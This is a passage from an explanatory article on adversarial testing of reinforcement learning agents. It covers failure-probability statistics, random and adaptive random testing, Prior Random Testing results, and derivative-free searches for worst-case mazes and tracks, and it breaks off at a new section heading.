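# Adversarial testing of reinforcement learning agents: searching for worst-case environments before deployment

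## The agent, the environments it may meet, and what counts as a failure

Adversarial testing of reinforcement learning agents is the deliberate search, before deployment, for environments in which a trained agent fails. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents to drive simulated cars, keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, and find a goal in a maze. These agents often do well on average, but some fail badly in a few situations that ordinary tests rarely include because they draw situations at random. An adversarial test looks for those situations while a failure still wastes only computing time.

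### Agent, episode and reward

The agent is the program under test. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and picks an action, such as a steering command. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, which in the systems discussed here is a neural network. Testing begins after training ends, so the policy stays fixed during testing.

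An episode is one run of the agent from start to end. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode as ending when the agent completes its task, fails, or runs out of time. The agent receives a reward at each step, and its score is the sum of those rewards over the episode. In the driving task used in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the reward grows with the car's speed along the centre of the track, and hitting a wall ends the episode with a large penalty. Most episodes involve chance, so the same agent can score differently on two runs in the same environment. Its expected reward in that environment is its score averaged over that chance.

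Most of this testing takes place in a simulator, a program that computes what each action does to the car, the robot or the maze-walker. A simulated crash breaks nothing, but a single run can take tens of seconds, according to Xu and colleagues, and a run outside the simulator also needs a physical car and someone to watch it. Testers therefore usually compare methods by the number of runs, or episodes, they use.

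### What the tester sets and what chance decides

Before an episode starts, the tester can choose the shape of the track, the positions of the parked cars or the robot's starting pose. Together, these choices make up the environment configuration, written x. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes the initial configuration, which is the test case, from the observations the agent takes as input. In its setup, the tester changes nothing after the agent's first action.

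The configuration alone doesn't settle how an episode ends. The agent may pick its actions partly by lot, and the simulator may add noise of its own. Uesato and colleagues gather all of this into one random quantity, Z, which the tester can neither observe nor set. They then write the outcome of an episode as c(x, Z), which equals 1 if the agent fails catastrophically and 0 if it does not. The failure probability of a single configuration is

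f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

with x held fixed while Z varies. To speak of the agent's failure probability overall, one also needs to know how often each configuration turns up. The configuration distribution, P_X, supplies this, and the overall failure probability is

p = E[c(X, Z)], with X drawn from P_X and Z drawn independently of it.

In other words, p is the average of f over the configurations that ordinary testing would draw.

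Part of Z comes from the agent itself. Uesato and colleagues found that their driving agent failed roughly half as often when it always took its most probable action as when it sampled from its learned probabilities. A tester therefore has to run the agent with the action rule it will use in deployment.

One episode would be enough to determine f(x) if there were no Z, since every f(x) would be 0 or 1, but Z makes a single episode a weak measurement. An agent that fails one run in ten in some configuration has a 90% chance of passing a single test there. Xu and colleagues list this among the limits of their experiments, which use one execution to decide whether a configuration counts as a failure.

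An invented example with round numbers shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose that 0.1% of the configurations drawn from P_X are hard, and that the agent fails on a hard configuration with probability 0.1. On all the others it fails once in a million episodes. Then

p = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1.01 failures in 10,000 episodes. Some 99% of those failures come from the hard configurations, even though these make up one draw in a thousand. The tester doesn't know in advance which configurations are the hard ones, and the agent is 100,000 times more likely to fail on them than on the rest. Agents this reliable do exist in the laboratory: the median humanoid agent in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes, which is rarer still.

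### Decisions that come before the search

Before searching for failures, the tester has to fix the configuration space (the set of configurations the test allows), a failure test, and the distribution P_X. The table lists the choices several research groups made. Its maze entry comes from *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, in which Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view.

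| Task | What a configuration specifies | What counts as a failure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 12 numbers for the positions and curvatures of the waypoints that define a track | The car hits a wall | Uesato and colleagues |
| Humanoid standing | The starting pose | The head drops below 0.7 metres | Uesato and colleagues |
| Maze navigation | The layout of the maze | The agent does not find the goal | Ruderman and colleagues |
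| Parking | 24 numbers for the goal slot, the car's starting pose and the occupied slots | The car collides or does not park | Xu and colleagues |
| Humanoid balance | 47 numbers for the initial joint state | The humanoid falls within 300 steps | Xu and colleagues |
| Road driving | 24 numbers, a command and a parameter for each of twelve track elements | The car leaves the road | Xu and colleagues |

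A computer must be able to check for a failure from the record of an episode. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats a failure as any violation of a stated safety property, and notes that engineers often write such properties in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about how quantities change over time. One of its examples, from aircraft collision avoidance, requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A single recorded flight can show that the aircraft broke this rule. But no finite recording can prove that an agent would never have reached its goal, so a failure such as "does not find the goal" in a maze needs a time limit. Another of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100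 seconds, and a recording can show that it failed to do so.

The test for failure can also be either yes-or-no or graded. With a graded measure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, the tester can see near misses and search towards them. Reward can serve as a graded measure, but it may reveal little about the agents one most wants to test. Lin and colleagues point out that a well-trained agent earns high reward almost everywhere. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful test gives the same reward, so the tester can't use reward to distinguish a comfortable success from a near failure.

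P_X deserves as much care as the failure test. The Stanford AI Lab, in its account of black-box validation, mentions expert knowledge and real-world data as the places from which such a model can come. In simulation, researchers often write a generator. For the race tracks, Uesato and colleagues drew waypoints at random and threw out any track that crossed itself. For the humanoid they ran a separately trained agent 100,000 times, discarded the opening ten seconds of every run and all the runs that ended in a fall, and used the states that remained, about 60 million of them, as starting poses. They left out the falls to make sure that an agent could stand from every pose in the test. (Whether an environment is solvable at all matters a good deal when one comes to judge a failure.)

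The choice of P_X affects p but not any f(x). In the example above, if hard configurations made up 1% of draws instead of 0.1%, p would rise almost tenfold with no change in the agent. A failure probability means little without its distribution. The humanoid agent that Xu and colleagues tested fell over when started from 6.6% of the states on which they re-ran it, while the median humanoid of 2018 fell once in 110,000 episodes. These rates don't show that humanoid control got worse, because the agents, starting states and failure tests were all different.

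### Average case and worst case

Testers usually report an agent's average score over P_X. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar practice across machine learning, where developers train a system on one set of data and test it on another, which measures its average-case performance. Worst-case evaluation looks for the configuration x with the lowest expected reward or, if the tester cares only about failures, the highest f(x), instead of averaging over configurations. Both quantities still average over chance within an episode.

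In the invented example, the agent succeeds in 99.99% of episodes on average but in only 90% of episodes in its worst configurations. Ruderman and colleagues looked for this kind of gap by asking whether the distribution of training and test environments contains biases that hide failures. They found agents with human-level average performance that could not find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes.

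How much the gap matters depends on how much harm a failure does. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car that causes accidents more often than once in 100 million miles then does more harm than good. The exact average would show this, because it includes the harm from accidents, but a tester has to estimate the average from a limited number of runs, which may include no accidents.

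A worst case is the worst environment within a stated set, the configuration space. This set has to exclude environments where no agent could succeed, such as a maze with no route to the goal or a road no car could follow. A tester with enough freedom can always build one, and we would learn nothing about the agent from its failure there. The configuration space is therefore defined before the search.

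### Changed environments and perturbed observations

The word "adversarial" came into machine learning largely through image classifiers. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph that a network classifies as a three-toed sloth with over 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to see, makes the network classify it as a race car with equal confidence. A similar attack on an agent alters its camera image slightly at each step, so that the agent acts on a false picture of its surroundings.

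A search over configurations instead builds another track or maze and lets the agent observe it truthfully. In contrast to earlier adversarial work on reinforcement learning, Uesato and colleagues don't let their adversary (the program that picks the tests) produce inputs from outside the distribution on which the agent trained. A failure under perturbed observations matters mainly if something could disturb the sensors in that way, whereas a failure on an unusual but legitimate track can happen without an attacker if someone drives there. Kohli and colleagues likewise say that adversarial tests should catch natural failures, such as those that come from poor generalisation.

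Configuration search also makes failures easier to identify. Researchers who perturb images usually keep the change tiny so they can assume the correct label stays the same. After a larger change, a person has to look at the image and decide what it shows. In a simulator, it is clear whether the car hit the wall, however much the track has changed. Uesato and colleagues recommend simulated environments as a testbed for this reason.

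### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the failure probability

Testers who set out to "find the failures" may have quite different goals. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x that makes the system violate its safety property.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that lead to a violation, find the one with the highest probability under the model of the environment.
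- Failure probability estimation: compute how often violations occur when x follows that model.

Their x is more general than a configuration. It can be a whole sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's moves, that an adversary applies during the episode. A configuration fixed at the start is the simplest case. In their basic formulation, the disturbances completely determine the outcome, so there is no Z. When there is a Z, falsification means choosing configurations and running episodes until one fails, and the most likely failing configuration is the x that maximizes the probability of meeting x multiplied by f(x). Uesato and colleagues study two of the tasks, which they call failure search and risk estimation.

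Each answer serves a different purpose. In the invented example, a failure search can stop as soon as the agent fails on one hard configuration. That gives the developers a fault to study, but doesn't tell them whether such configurations make up one draw in a thousand or one in a billion. Knowing the likeliest failure helps them decide what to repair first. To estimate p, they need runs that represent every kind of failure in proportion to its probability. A method that keeps returning to the same region of failures would give a poor estimate, even if it is excellent for failure search.

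All three tasks treat the system as a black box, meaning that the tester runs it and observes its behaviour without analysing the network inside. Formal verification tries to prove that no failure exists, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and is hard to scale to large systems. Corso and colleagues describe black-box testing as often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. A black-box search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist, although confidence in the system can grow as testing continues.

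### Where the methods come from

Control engineers worked on falsification before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning agents. They wrote a requirement for a controller, measured how close a simulated run came to breaking it, and used an optimiser to find runs that came closer. Corso and colleagues trace the use of general-purpose optimisers in falsification software to tools from 2010 and 2011. Methods for estimating p come from rare-event simulation, a field of statistics that deals with events too infrequent to count directly. One of its main techniques, importance sampling, makes the rare event happen more often than it naturally would, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Uesato and colleagues adopted this technique for learned agents.

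Their work was one of two approaches that DeepMind researchers developed in 2018 and that Kohli and colleagues presented together in a DeepMind post in March 2019. In the approach used in the maze experiments, the tester minimises the agent's expected reward by derivative-free optimisation, which uses only the scores of the environments it tries and needs no formula for how the score would change if a wall moved. In the other, the tester trains an adversarial value function, a model that predicts from past experience which situations are most likely to make the agent fail, and runs the test episodes on those situations. Kohli and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary and as a small part of a growing space of possible algorithms.

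Researchers still work on these tasks, although the particular algorithms have changed. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that shares three authors with the survey, still covers falsification and failure probability estimation. Software-engineering researchers such as Xu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues published new failure-search methods in 2026.

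## How many random episodes it takes to see a rare failure

In random testing, which testers also call vanilla Monte Carlo, the tester draws a configuration from P_X, runs one episode, notes whether the agent failed, and repeats. Every episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, so the chance that n episodes in a row all pass is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np),

where the approximation is good when p is small. The product np is the number of failures the tester should expect. When it equals 1, the tester still sees no failure 37% of the time, and when it equals 3, about 5% of the time.

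In the invented example above, p was about 0.000101. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, e^(−np) must equal 0.05, so the tester needs n = 2.996/p, or about 29,700 episodes, of which only about 30 start from a hard configuration.

For the median humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues, with p = 1/110,000, the same 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 330,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 episodes, more than the roughly 275,000 the agent trained on, would still see no failures about 6.5% of the time. The most reliable of their five humanoid agents failed once in 180,000 episodes, so 300,000 episodes would reveal no failures 19% of the time. Random testing needed 77 hours on average to find one failure of the median agent, so reaching a 95% chance would take nearly ten days.

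An appendix to the same paper incorrectly states that even 2/p episodes leave a more than 50% chance of seeing no failure. The formula printed just before that statement gives e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance drops below 50% after about 0.69/p episodes. The paper's experiments don't depend on the incorrect figure.

### What a clean run proves

The same formula also works backwards. If n episodes produce no failure, the largest p that would still have had a 5% chance of such luck solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so

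p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n random episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without a complication. At n = 30 the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, and the gap shrinks as n grows. A thousand episodes without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if p were above 3/n, at least 95 in 100 such tests would have produced at least one failure.

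Uesato and colleagues met this limit when they ran 160,000 random episodes on each of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at intervals during training. The episodes used 231 processor-days, and two versions never failed. For those two, they used a failure probability of 1/160,000, which they describe as conservative. That is conservative compared with zero, but the 95% upper bound is three times as high, about 1 in 53,000.

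The bound also depends on how many episodes the tester ran. An agent with 1,000 clean episodes gets a bound a hundred times worse than one with 100,000, even if the two are equally safe, so the rule is a bad way to rank agents. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives a related warning from medical statistics that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. The bound covers only the policy under test, on configurations drawn from the tester's P_X. If the developers retrain the agent, the count of clean episodes goes back to zero.

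### Rare failures and average reward

Average reward might seem to need fewer episodes, since every episode contributes to it and not only the failures. For many tasks it does settle quickly. Suppose the loss in an episode always lies between 0 and a. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, then guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the true mean loss exceeds the measured one by less than ε, provided that

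n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With losses between 0 and 1, about 600 episodes are enough for ε = 0.05 at 95% confidence. But the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the maximum loss, so if a crash has a loss of 1,000, the same accuracy takes a million times as many episodes.

Uesato and colleagues call such losses heavy-tailed. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they find that the car company in their example would need 10^16 times as many trips as it would if crashes cost no more than ordinary driving earns. That number is too pessimistic because the inequality ignores how rare crashes are. A direct calculation gives a smaller number, but it is still hardly practical.

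Suppose a company's self-driving car scores +1 for each mile without a crash and −100 million for each crash, and it crashes on average twice in 100 million miles. Its true average score is about −1 per mile, so the company should keep it off the road. If the company tests the car for 10 million miles, there is an 82% chance that it doesn't crash and the measured average is +1. There is a 16% chance that it crashes once and the average is −9. The results average out to −1 over many such tests, but no single test gives a figure close to that. The company would have to drive about 800 million miles to bring the standard error down to 0.5.

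An agent in training has the same problem, because it also learns from random episodes and hardly ever encounters its rarest failures. Across the 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, reliability rose and fell instead of improving steadily, so a developer who kept the last version wouldn't have got a robust agent. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary tasks, where the average return usually rises during training.

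Random testing still has strengths. The fraction of episodes that fail is an unbiased estimate of p for any agent, although estimating p to a useful accuracy takes more episodes than seeing a single failure, as a later section explains. A run with no failures still gives an upper bound on p. The tester needs no model of the agent, no graded measure of failure and no guess about where the failures lie. Choosing the next test also takes almost no computation. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* compares random testing with an idealised systematic tester that learns something new from every test but must also spend time analysing each one. If that analysis takes longer than a certain threshold, random testing is more efficient.

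### Spreading the tests out

One improvement that takes little effort is to avoid testing close to places where the agent has already passed. This helps only if failures cluster, as they often do in conventional software. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) collects the evidence, including a study of control functions for nuclear reactors in which virtually every fault caused failures in a single connected region of the inputs. Software testers distinguish compact blocks of failures, long thin strips, and isolated points. Where failures form blocks or strips, the passing inputs also form large regions, so a test far from all earlier passes is more likely to fail than one right beside them.

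Adaptive random testing is a family of methods that build on this. The original version picks each new test as follows:

1. Draw k candidates at random.
2. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
3. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, and discard the others.

Chen and colleagues report results on 12 numerical programs into which researchers had inserted errors. In most cases the average number of tests up to the first failure, known as the F-measure, was 30–50% lower than with random testing.

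Chen and Merkel proved in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) that a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the region where the agent fails, but not its location, can reduce the average number of tests by at most half compared with random testing. If the region fills 1% of the space, random testing needs 100 tests on average to hit it. The tester's best strategy is to lay out a regular grid of 100 points, exactly one of which must fall inside the region, and try them in any order. This takes 50.5 tests on average.

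Even the smaller saving is disputed. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that all the published support came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. Later work only partly answers this objection. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, reviewed 140 papers and found only one that simulated failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which is roughly the humanoid agent's rate. Most simulations used four dimensions or fewer. By the end of 2017, more than 55 studies had tested on artificial faults and only 12 had found real ones. The reliance on artificial faults is a serious problem if one agrees with Meyer (2011), who in *Testing insights* refuses to believe any conclusion about testing that rests on them.

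Huang and colleagues conclude that the method works best when failures are rare and fill a few compact regions of a low-dimensional space, and that it can do worse than random testing in other cases. Computing the distances also takes time, so they advise using the method when running a test takes much longer than choosing one. Simulated episodes often meet that condition.

Adaptive random testing covers the configuration space evenly regardless of P_X, so the share of failing tests no longer estimates p and the 3/n bound no longer holds. A tester who wants both to find a failure quickly and to bound p has to run two sets of tests.

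### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, adds information about where failures are likely to be. It assumes that the people who design a task usually know what makes it hard. In Cart Pole, for example, a cart that starts near the end of its range with the pole already tipping is harder to save than one at rest in the middle. Before testing starts, the tester marks the hardest value of each configuration number. The algorithm then tries configurations near those values early while still covering the rest of the space.

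It builds each new test one dimension at a time, because finding the emptiest spot in a space of many dimensions is computationally intractable, while on a line it's easy. The steps are:

1. Pick the first test at random.
2. In each dimension, sort the values of the earlier tests and find the spot farthest from all of them, which lies either midway between two neighbours or at an end of the range.
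3. Take the dimension in which this distance is largest relative to the range, and give the new test a value at or near that spot.
4. Keep only the earlier tests that lie close to this value, drop the dimension, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains until every dimension has a value.
5. When the list is complete, apply a mapping that moves the ends of each range to the values the tester marked as hardest.

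Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and the earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The point 1 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, is only 0.2 from the nearest one. The next test is therefore at 1, and the one after it is at 0.5. This rule favours the ends of the range, which suits Cart Pole, where the extremes are the hard cases. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the hardest start is at rest near the bottom. For this environment, the mapping therefore reverses each half of the range, which moves both ends to the middle and keeps the spacing even.

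In step 4, the algorithm keeps a share n^(−1/M) of the tests when choosing the nth test in M dimensions. For the hundredth test in two dimensions, it keeps the nearest 10% of tests. The confidence λ controls how tightly new values cluster around the chosen spot. At λ = 1, they scatter evenly over the gap. Lin and colleagues used λ = 20, which keeps most of them very close to the spot. The algorithm doesn't use rewards or test outcomes, so a tester can generate the whole list of tests before running any episodes.

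### How it compared

The experiments used four standard tasks. A configuration has 4 numbers in Cart Pole, 2 in Lunar Lander (the initial push on a spacecraft that must land on a pad), 2 in Mountain Car, and 47 in a walking humanoid task (small deviations from a standing pose). Lin and colleagues trained each agent until it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. The final failure counts were 226, 164, 56 and 112. The team fixed the random seed during execution, so a given configuration always had the same outcome, and checked that the hardest configurations were solvable. Meyer's objection doesn't apply here because nobody planted these faults.

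They compared Prior Random Testing with random testing and four published methods. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz alter earlier test cases, preferring those in which the agent earned little reward or reached unfamiliar situations. QD generates test cases by genetic search and tries to keep the agent's behaviour varied. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators, to produce test cases. The table shows the average number of tests up to the first failure, over 20 runs. The third row, included as a check, is 100,000 divided by the failure count, which is the average number of tests random testing should need in the long run.

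| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing, measured | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Random testing, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

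Prior Random Testing took 87% less effort than was measured for random testing on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 80% less on Mountain Car and 58% less on the humanoid. These results are the basis for the claim that the method reduces testing effort by over 50%, although one passage of the paper puts the reduction at "at least 40%".

The lower figure is safer. Chen, Kuo and Merkel (2004), in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure*, showed that the number of random tests up to the first failure follows a geometric distribution. For rare failures, its standard deviation is about as large as its mean, so an average over 20 runs has a standard error of about 22% of the mean. The random tests on the humanoid were somewhat unlucky. Measured against the expected 893 tests, the saving is 41%, which is within the 50% that spreading alone could achieve in principle. So the humanoid result doesn't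 show that marking the hard configurations helped. The savings on the other three tasks are well above that limit, so the knowledge of location must have contributed to them.

The method also added almost no overhead. On the humanoid, it took about 0.32 seconds per test, including the simulation, compared with 0.31 for random testing.

Plain random testing beat all four published methods on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the humanoid none of them needed fewer tests than random testing would be expected to need. Most of the methods use reward to guide the search, which doesn't help in Cart Pole and is misleading in Lunar Lander, where some safe landings in the middle of the range also score low. In Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 random passing tests that both fuzzers received in advance. Drawing 2,000 random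 tests gives a 67% chance of hitting a failure in Mountain Car and a 99% chance in Cart Pole, so a tester who wants just one failure would often find it during this preparation. The methods' developers had a different goal, and mostly judged them by how many failures they find in total.

With only 20 runs, Prior Random Testing's lead over CureFuzz and QD on the humanoid was not statistically significant. But its worst run took 1,461 tests, while the worst runs of CureFuzz and QD each took nearly 8,000.

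Lin and colleagues then mapped where agents fail, using up to 100,000 tests for each of several agents trained with eight algorithms. They left out the humanoid because even two values in each of its 47 dimensions make about 140 trillion combinations. In the other three tasks, they found block-shaped failure regions that roughly matched the hard configurations and appeared in the same task across different training algorithms. This is encouraging for the method because a tester can mark the hard values once per task rather than once for every agent. The match was imperfect in Mountain Car, where the agent's failures lay to one side of the marked point, which helps explain the 444 tests.

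They also found failures at isolated points, scattered far from any conditions that would look hard given the task. Prior Random Testing finds these only because its coverage is even, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it does so inefficiently.

All four agents fail far more often than the 2018 humanoid. If the largest reduction in the table, 87%, applied to an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, a tester would still need about 14,000 episodes to find one failure. Predictors that learn from the agent's training failures have achieved much larger reductions on that humanoid.

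## Searching without gradients for the environment with the lowest expected reward

Random testing and the methods that spread tests out choose each configuration without using the agent's scores. A search can use them. If the agent earned less in one maze than in another, the tester tries more mazes like the first. The aim is to find

x* = argmin J(x), with J(x) = E[R(x, Z)],

where R(x, Z) is the total reward of an episode, the average runs over Z, and x ranges over the configuration space. P_X doesn't appear in this objective. A maze that P_X would produce once in a billion draws counts as much as a common one, so the search can reveal how badly the agent may do, but not how often.

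A tester who cares only about failures can minimise the probability of success, 1 − f(x), instead. This is equivalent to minimising expected reward when every success earns 1 and every failure earns 0, but with other rewards the two objectives can select different configurations. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), for example, agents walk through mazes on a 16 × 16 grid. An agent that reaches the goal within 648 steps earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the limit it used; otherwise it earns nothing. Suppose an agent always reaches the goal of maze A on the last permitted step, while in maze B it arrives after 32 steps one time in five and otherwise never. Its expected reward is 0.1 in A and about 0.19 in B. A search for the lowest expected reward would therefore select A, even though the agent always succeeds there and fails four times in five in B.

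Both objectives are also lowest in a maze with no route to the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which is about generating environments for training, warns that an adversary that only minimises the agent's reward often produces unsolvable environments. A search program should therefore check each new maze for a route before it runs the agent. A later section covers another remedy, which is to search for high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and what a good policy could have earned. The time limit must also be long enough for the agent to reach the goal. The grid mazes allow 648 steps, enough for an optimal agent to finish any solvable maze of that size, so running out of time is a failure of the agent and not a result of the limit.

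### Why the tester rarely has a gradient

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually compute a gradient, because a smooth formula connects the pixels to the classifier's answer. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the answer worse. In a reinforcement learning environment, the position of a wall affects the reward at the end of an episode through hundreds of steps of simulator code, and the agent may choose its action at random at each step. Most simulators don't provide derivatives. Some changes, such as adding a wall, can't be made gradually, and a small change can alter the reward sharply, as when a car clips a barrier it would otherwise have cleared by a centimetre.

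A tester could estimate the slope by changing one number at a time and running the agent again, but this takes many episodes when scores are noisy. Suppose a small change lowers the probability of success from 0.90 to 0.89. The tester needs about 7,500 episodes at each of the two settings just to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the difference. With 47 numbers in the configuration, as in the humanoid tasks, one step of the search requires running the agent at 48 settings, or about 360,000 episodes in total.

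Derivative-free methods avoid estimating slopes this precisely. They compare candidates by their scores, and mostly need only to get the ranking roughly right.

### Four ways to choose the next candidate

Local search by mutation is the simplest of these methods. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. Draw a few configurations from P_X, run several episodes on each, and keep the one with the lowest average reward.
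2. Make altered copies of it, for instance by moving one wall, and throw out any that break the rules of the configuration space.
3. Run several episodes on each copy.
4. If the worst-scoring copy scores below the current configuration, put it in that one's place.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or no copy scores lower for many rounds, then start again from a new random draw.

This method suits mazes and other layouts that are easy to edit but hard to describe with a few meaningful numbers. A 16 × 16 grid of walls and empty cells allows more than 10^77 layouts, far too many to try, but only 256 of them differ from a given maze in a single cell. A tester can run ten episodes on each of those in 2,560 episodes. The search relies on hard mazes being one edit away from mazes that are already somewhat hard. It also gets stuck when every small edit makes the maze easier, so it needs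 the restarts in step 5.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of configurations. In each generation, the program scores them all, discards those on which the agent did well, and replaces them with offspring of the rest. An offspring may be a mutated copy of one parent or a combination of two. If a configuration is a road made of twelve track elements, an offspring can take the first five from one road and the last seven from another. Combination helps when parts of a configuration cause trouble on their own, such as a sharp bend that unsettles the car wherever it appears. It helps less with mazes, because halves of two different mazes may not connect. The search can also pursue several unrelated kinds of failure at once, and many computers can score the population in parallel. The search needs many episodes, but some testers reduce the number by running it on a learned model, as a later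 section describes.

In the cross-entropy method, the program stores a probability distribution over configurations. It draws, say, 1,000 configurations from the distribution, scores them, and keeps the 100 with the lowest rewards, known as the elite. Then it fits the distribution to the elite and draws again. With a normal distribution, fitting means setting the mean and variance to those of the elite. The method works well when a configuration is a list of numbers of moderate length and the failures lie in one region. If there are two separate regions, a single normal distribution will either settle on one of them or spread over both and the safe configurations between them.

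The distribution can also shrink too soon. Suppose a configuration is a single number x, initially drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the agent's reward falls steadily as x grows. The worst-scoring tenth of the first draws has a mean of about 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.41. After the second round, the mean is 2.48 and the standard deviation 0.17. The steps keep getting shorter, and the mean never passes 2.98. If the agent fails only when x exceeds 4, the search stalls before reaching the failures, even though the reward keeps falling in their direction. Random draws from the original distribution would exceed 4 about once in 32,000 tries. The usual fix is to slow the fall in variance, for instance by averaging the new variance with the old one or adding a little to it in every round.

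Bayesian optimisation is meant for cases where each episode is slow or costly. After every test, the program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untested x, the model gives a predicted reward μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The program then tests the x with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x),

where κ sets how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.80 for one track with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.85 for another with an uncertainty of 0.15. With κ = 2, the values are 0.76 and 0.55, so the program tests the second track, which may turn out to be far worse than predicted. With κ = 0, it would test the first. The model can also take account of noise in the scores, which the other three methods don't do by themselves. Its weakness is scale. The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube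 of the number of tests, and in a space of dozens of dimensions most configurations are so far from any earlier test that the model has little to say about them.

The cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation work most naturally on lists of numbers. To apply them to structures such as mazes and buildings, a tester can use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a complete, plausible environment, and search over those numbers. Everett, Cobb and colleagues, in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used such a model to search for environment settings that maximise the agent's reward and for settings that minimise it. This kind of search can find only environments that the generative model can produce.

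### Simple mazes that defeat good agents

Ruderman and colleagues used a search of this kind to find the simple mazes that defeated their agents. In ordinary tests, the mazes came from a procedural generator, a program that builds a new layout each time. For the search, the researchers optimised the maze's structure to make the agents do badly.

A histogram in DeepMind's post on the work shows that most mazes have a failure probability near 0 and a small fraction have one near 1. Kohli and colleagues say in the post that random sampling almost never produces mazes with a high failure probability. This explains how agents can match human performance on average and still fail completely on some mazes. If mazes with f(x) close to 1 make up a share q of the draws from P_X, they add about q to the overall failure probability p. If q is one in a million, they add about a millionth, which no ordinary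 test would detect. The search therefore gave no reason to doubt the agents' average scores, but it showed that the agents lacked the general ability to find their way through mazes that many people would have assumed from those scores.

The researchers also simplified the failing mazes by removing walls, and they could remove many without lowering the failure probability much. Removing a wall can only shorten the best path to the goal or leave it unchanged, so the simplified maze is at least as easy for a competent navigator. The failures are therefore much harder to attribute to the difficulty of the maze, and an agent that gets lost in a nearly empty one clearly has a flaw.

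A tester can use the same method on other tasks. After finding a configuration where the agent fails, the tester removes one element, runs the agent several times, and keeps the change if the agent still fails about as often. The tester repeats this until no more elements can be removed. The failure seems to depend on the elements that remain, so developers have much less to look through. Software engineers have long reduced crashing inputs this way. Because each removal is tested with new episodes, the procedure also exposes a maze that looked bad only by chance.

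The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures. This suggests that the agents share a cause of failure, perhaps the mazes they trained on or the way they were rewarded, rather than each network having its own quirks. Shared failures also save testers some work. Mazes in which an older agent failed are a sensible first test for a new one, and testers can search using a fast agent before trying the results on a slow one. But a new agent that passes all of these mazes may still fail in others, so testers need to run a new search for it.

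### Agents that fail when a game gets easier

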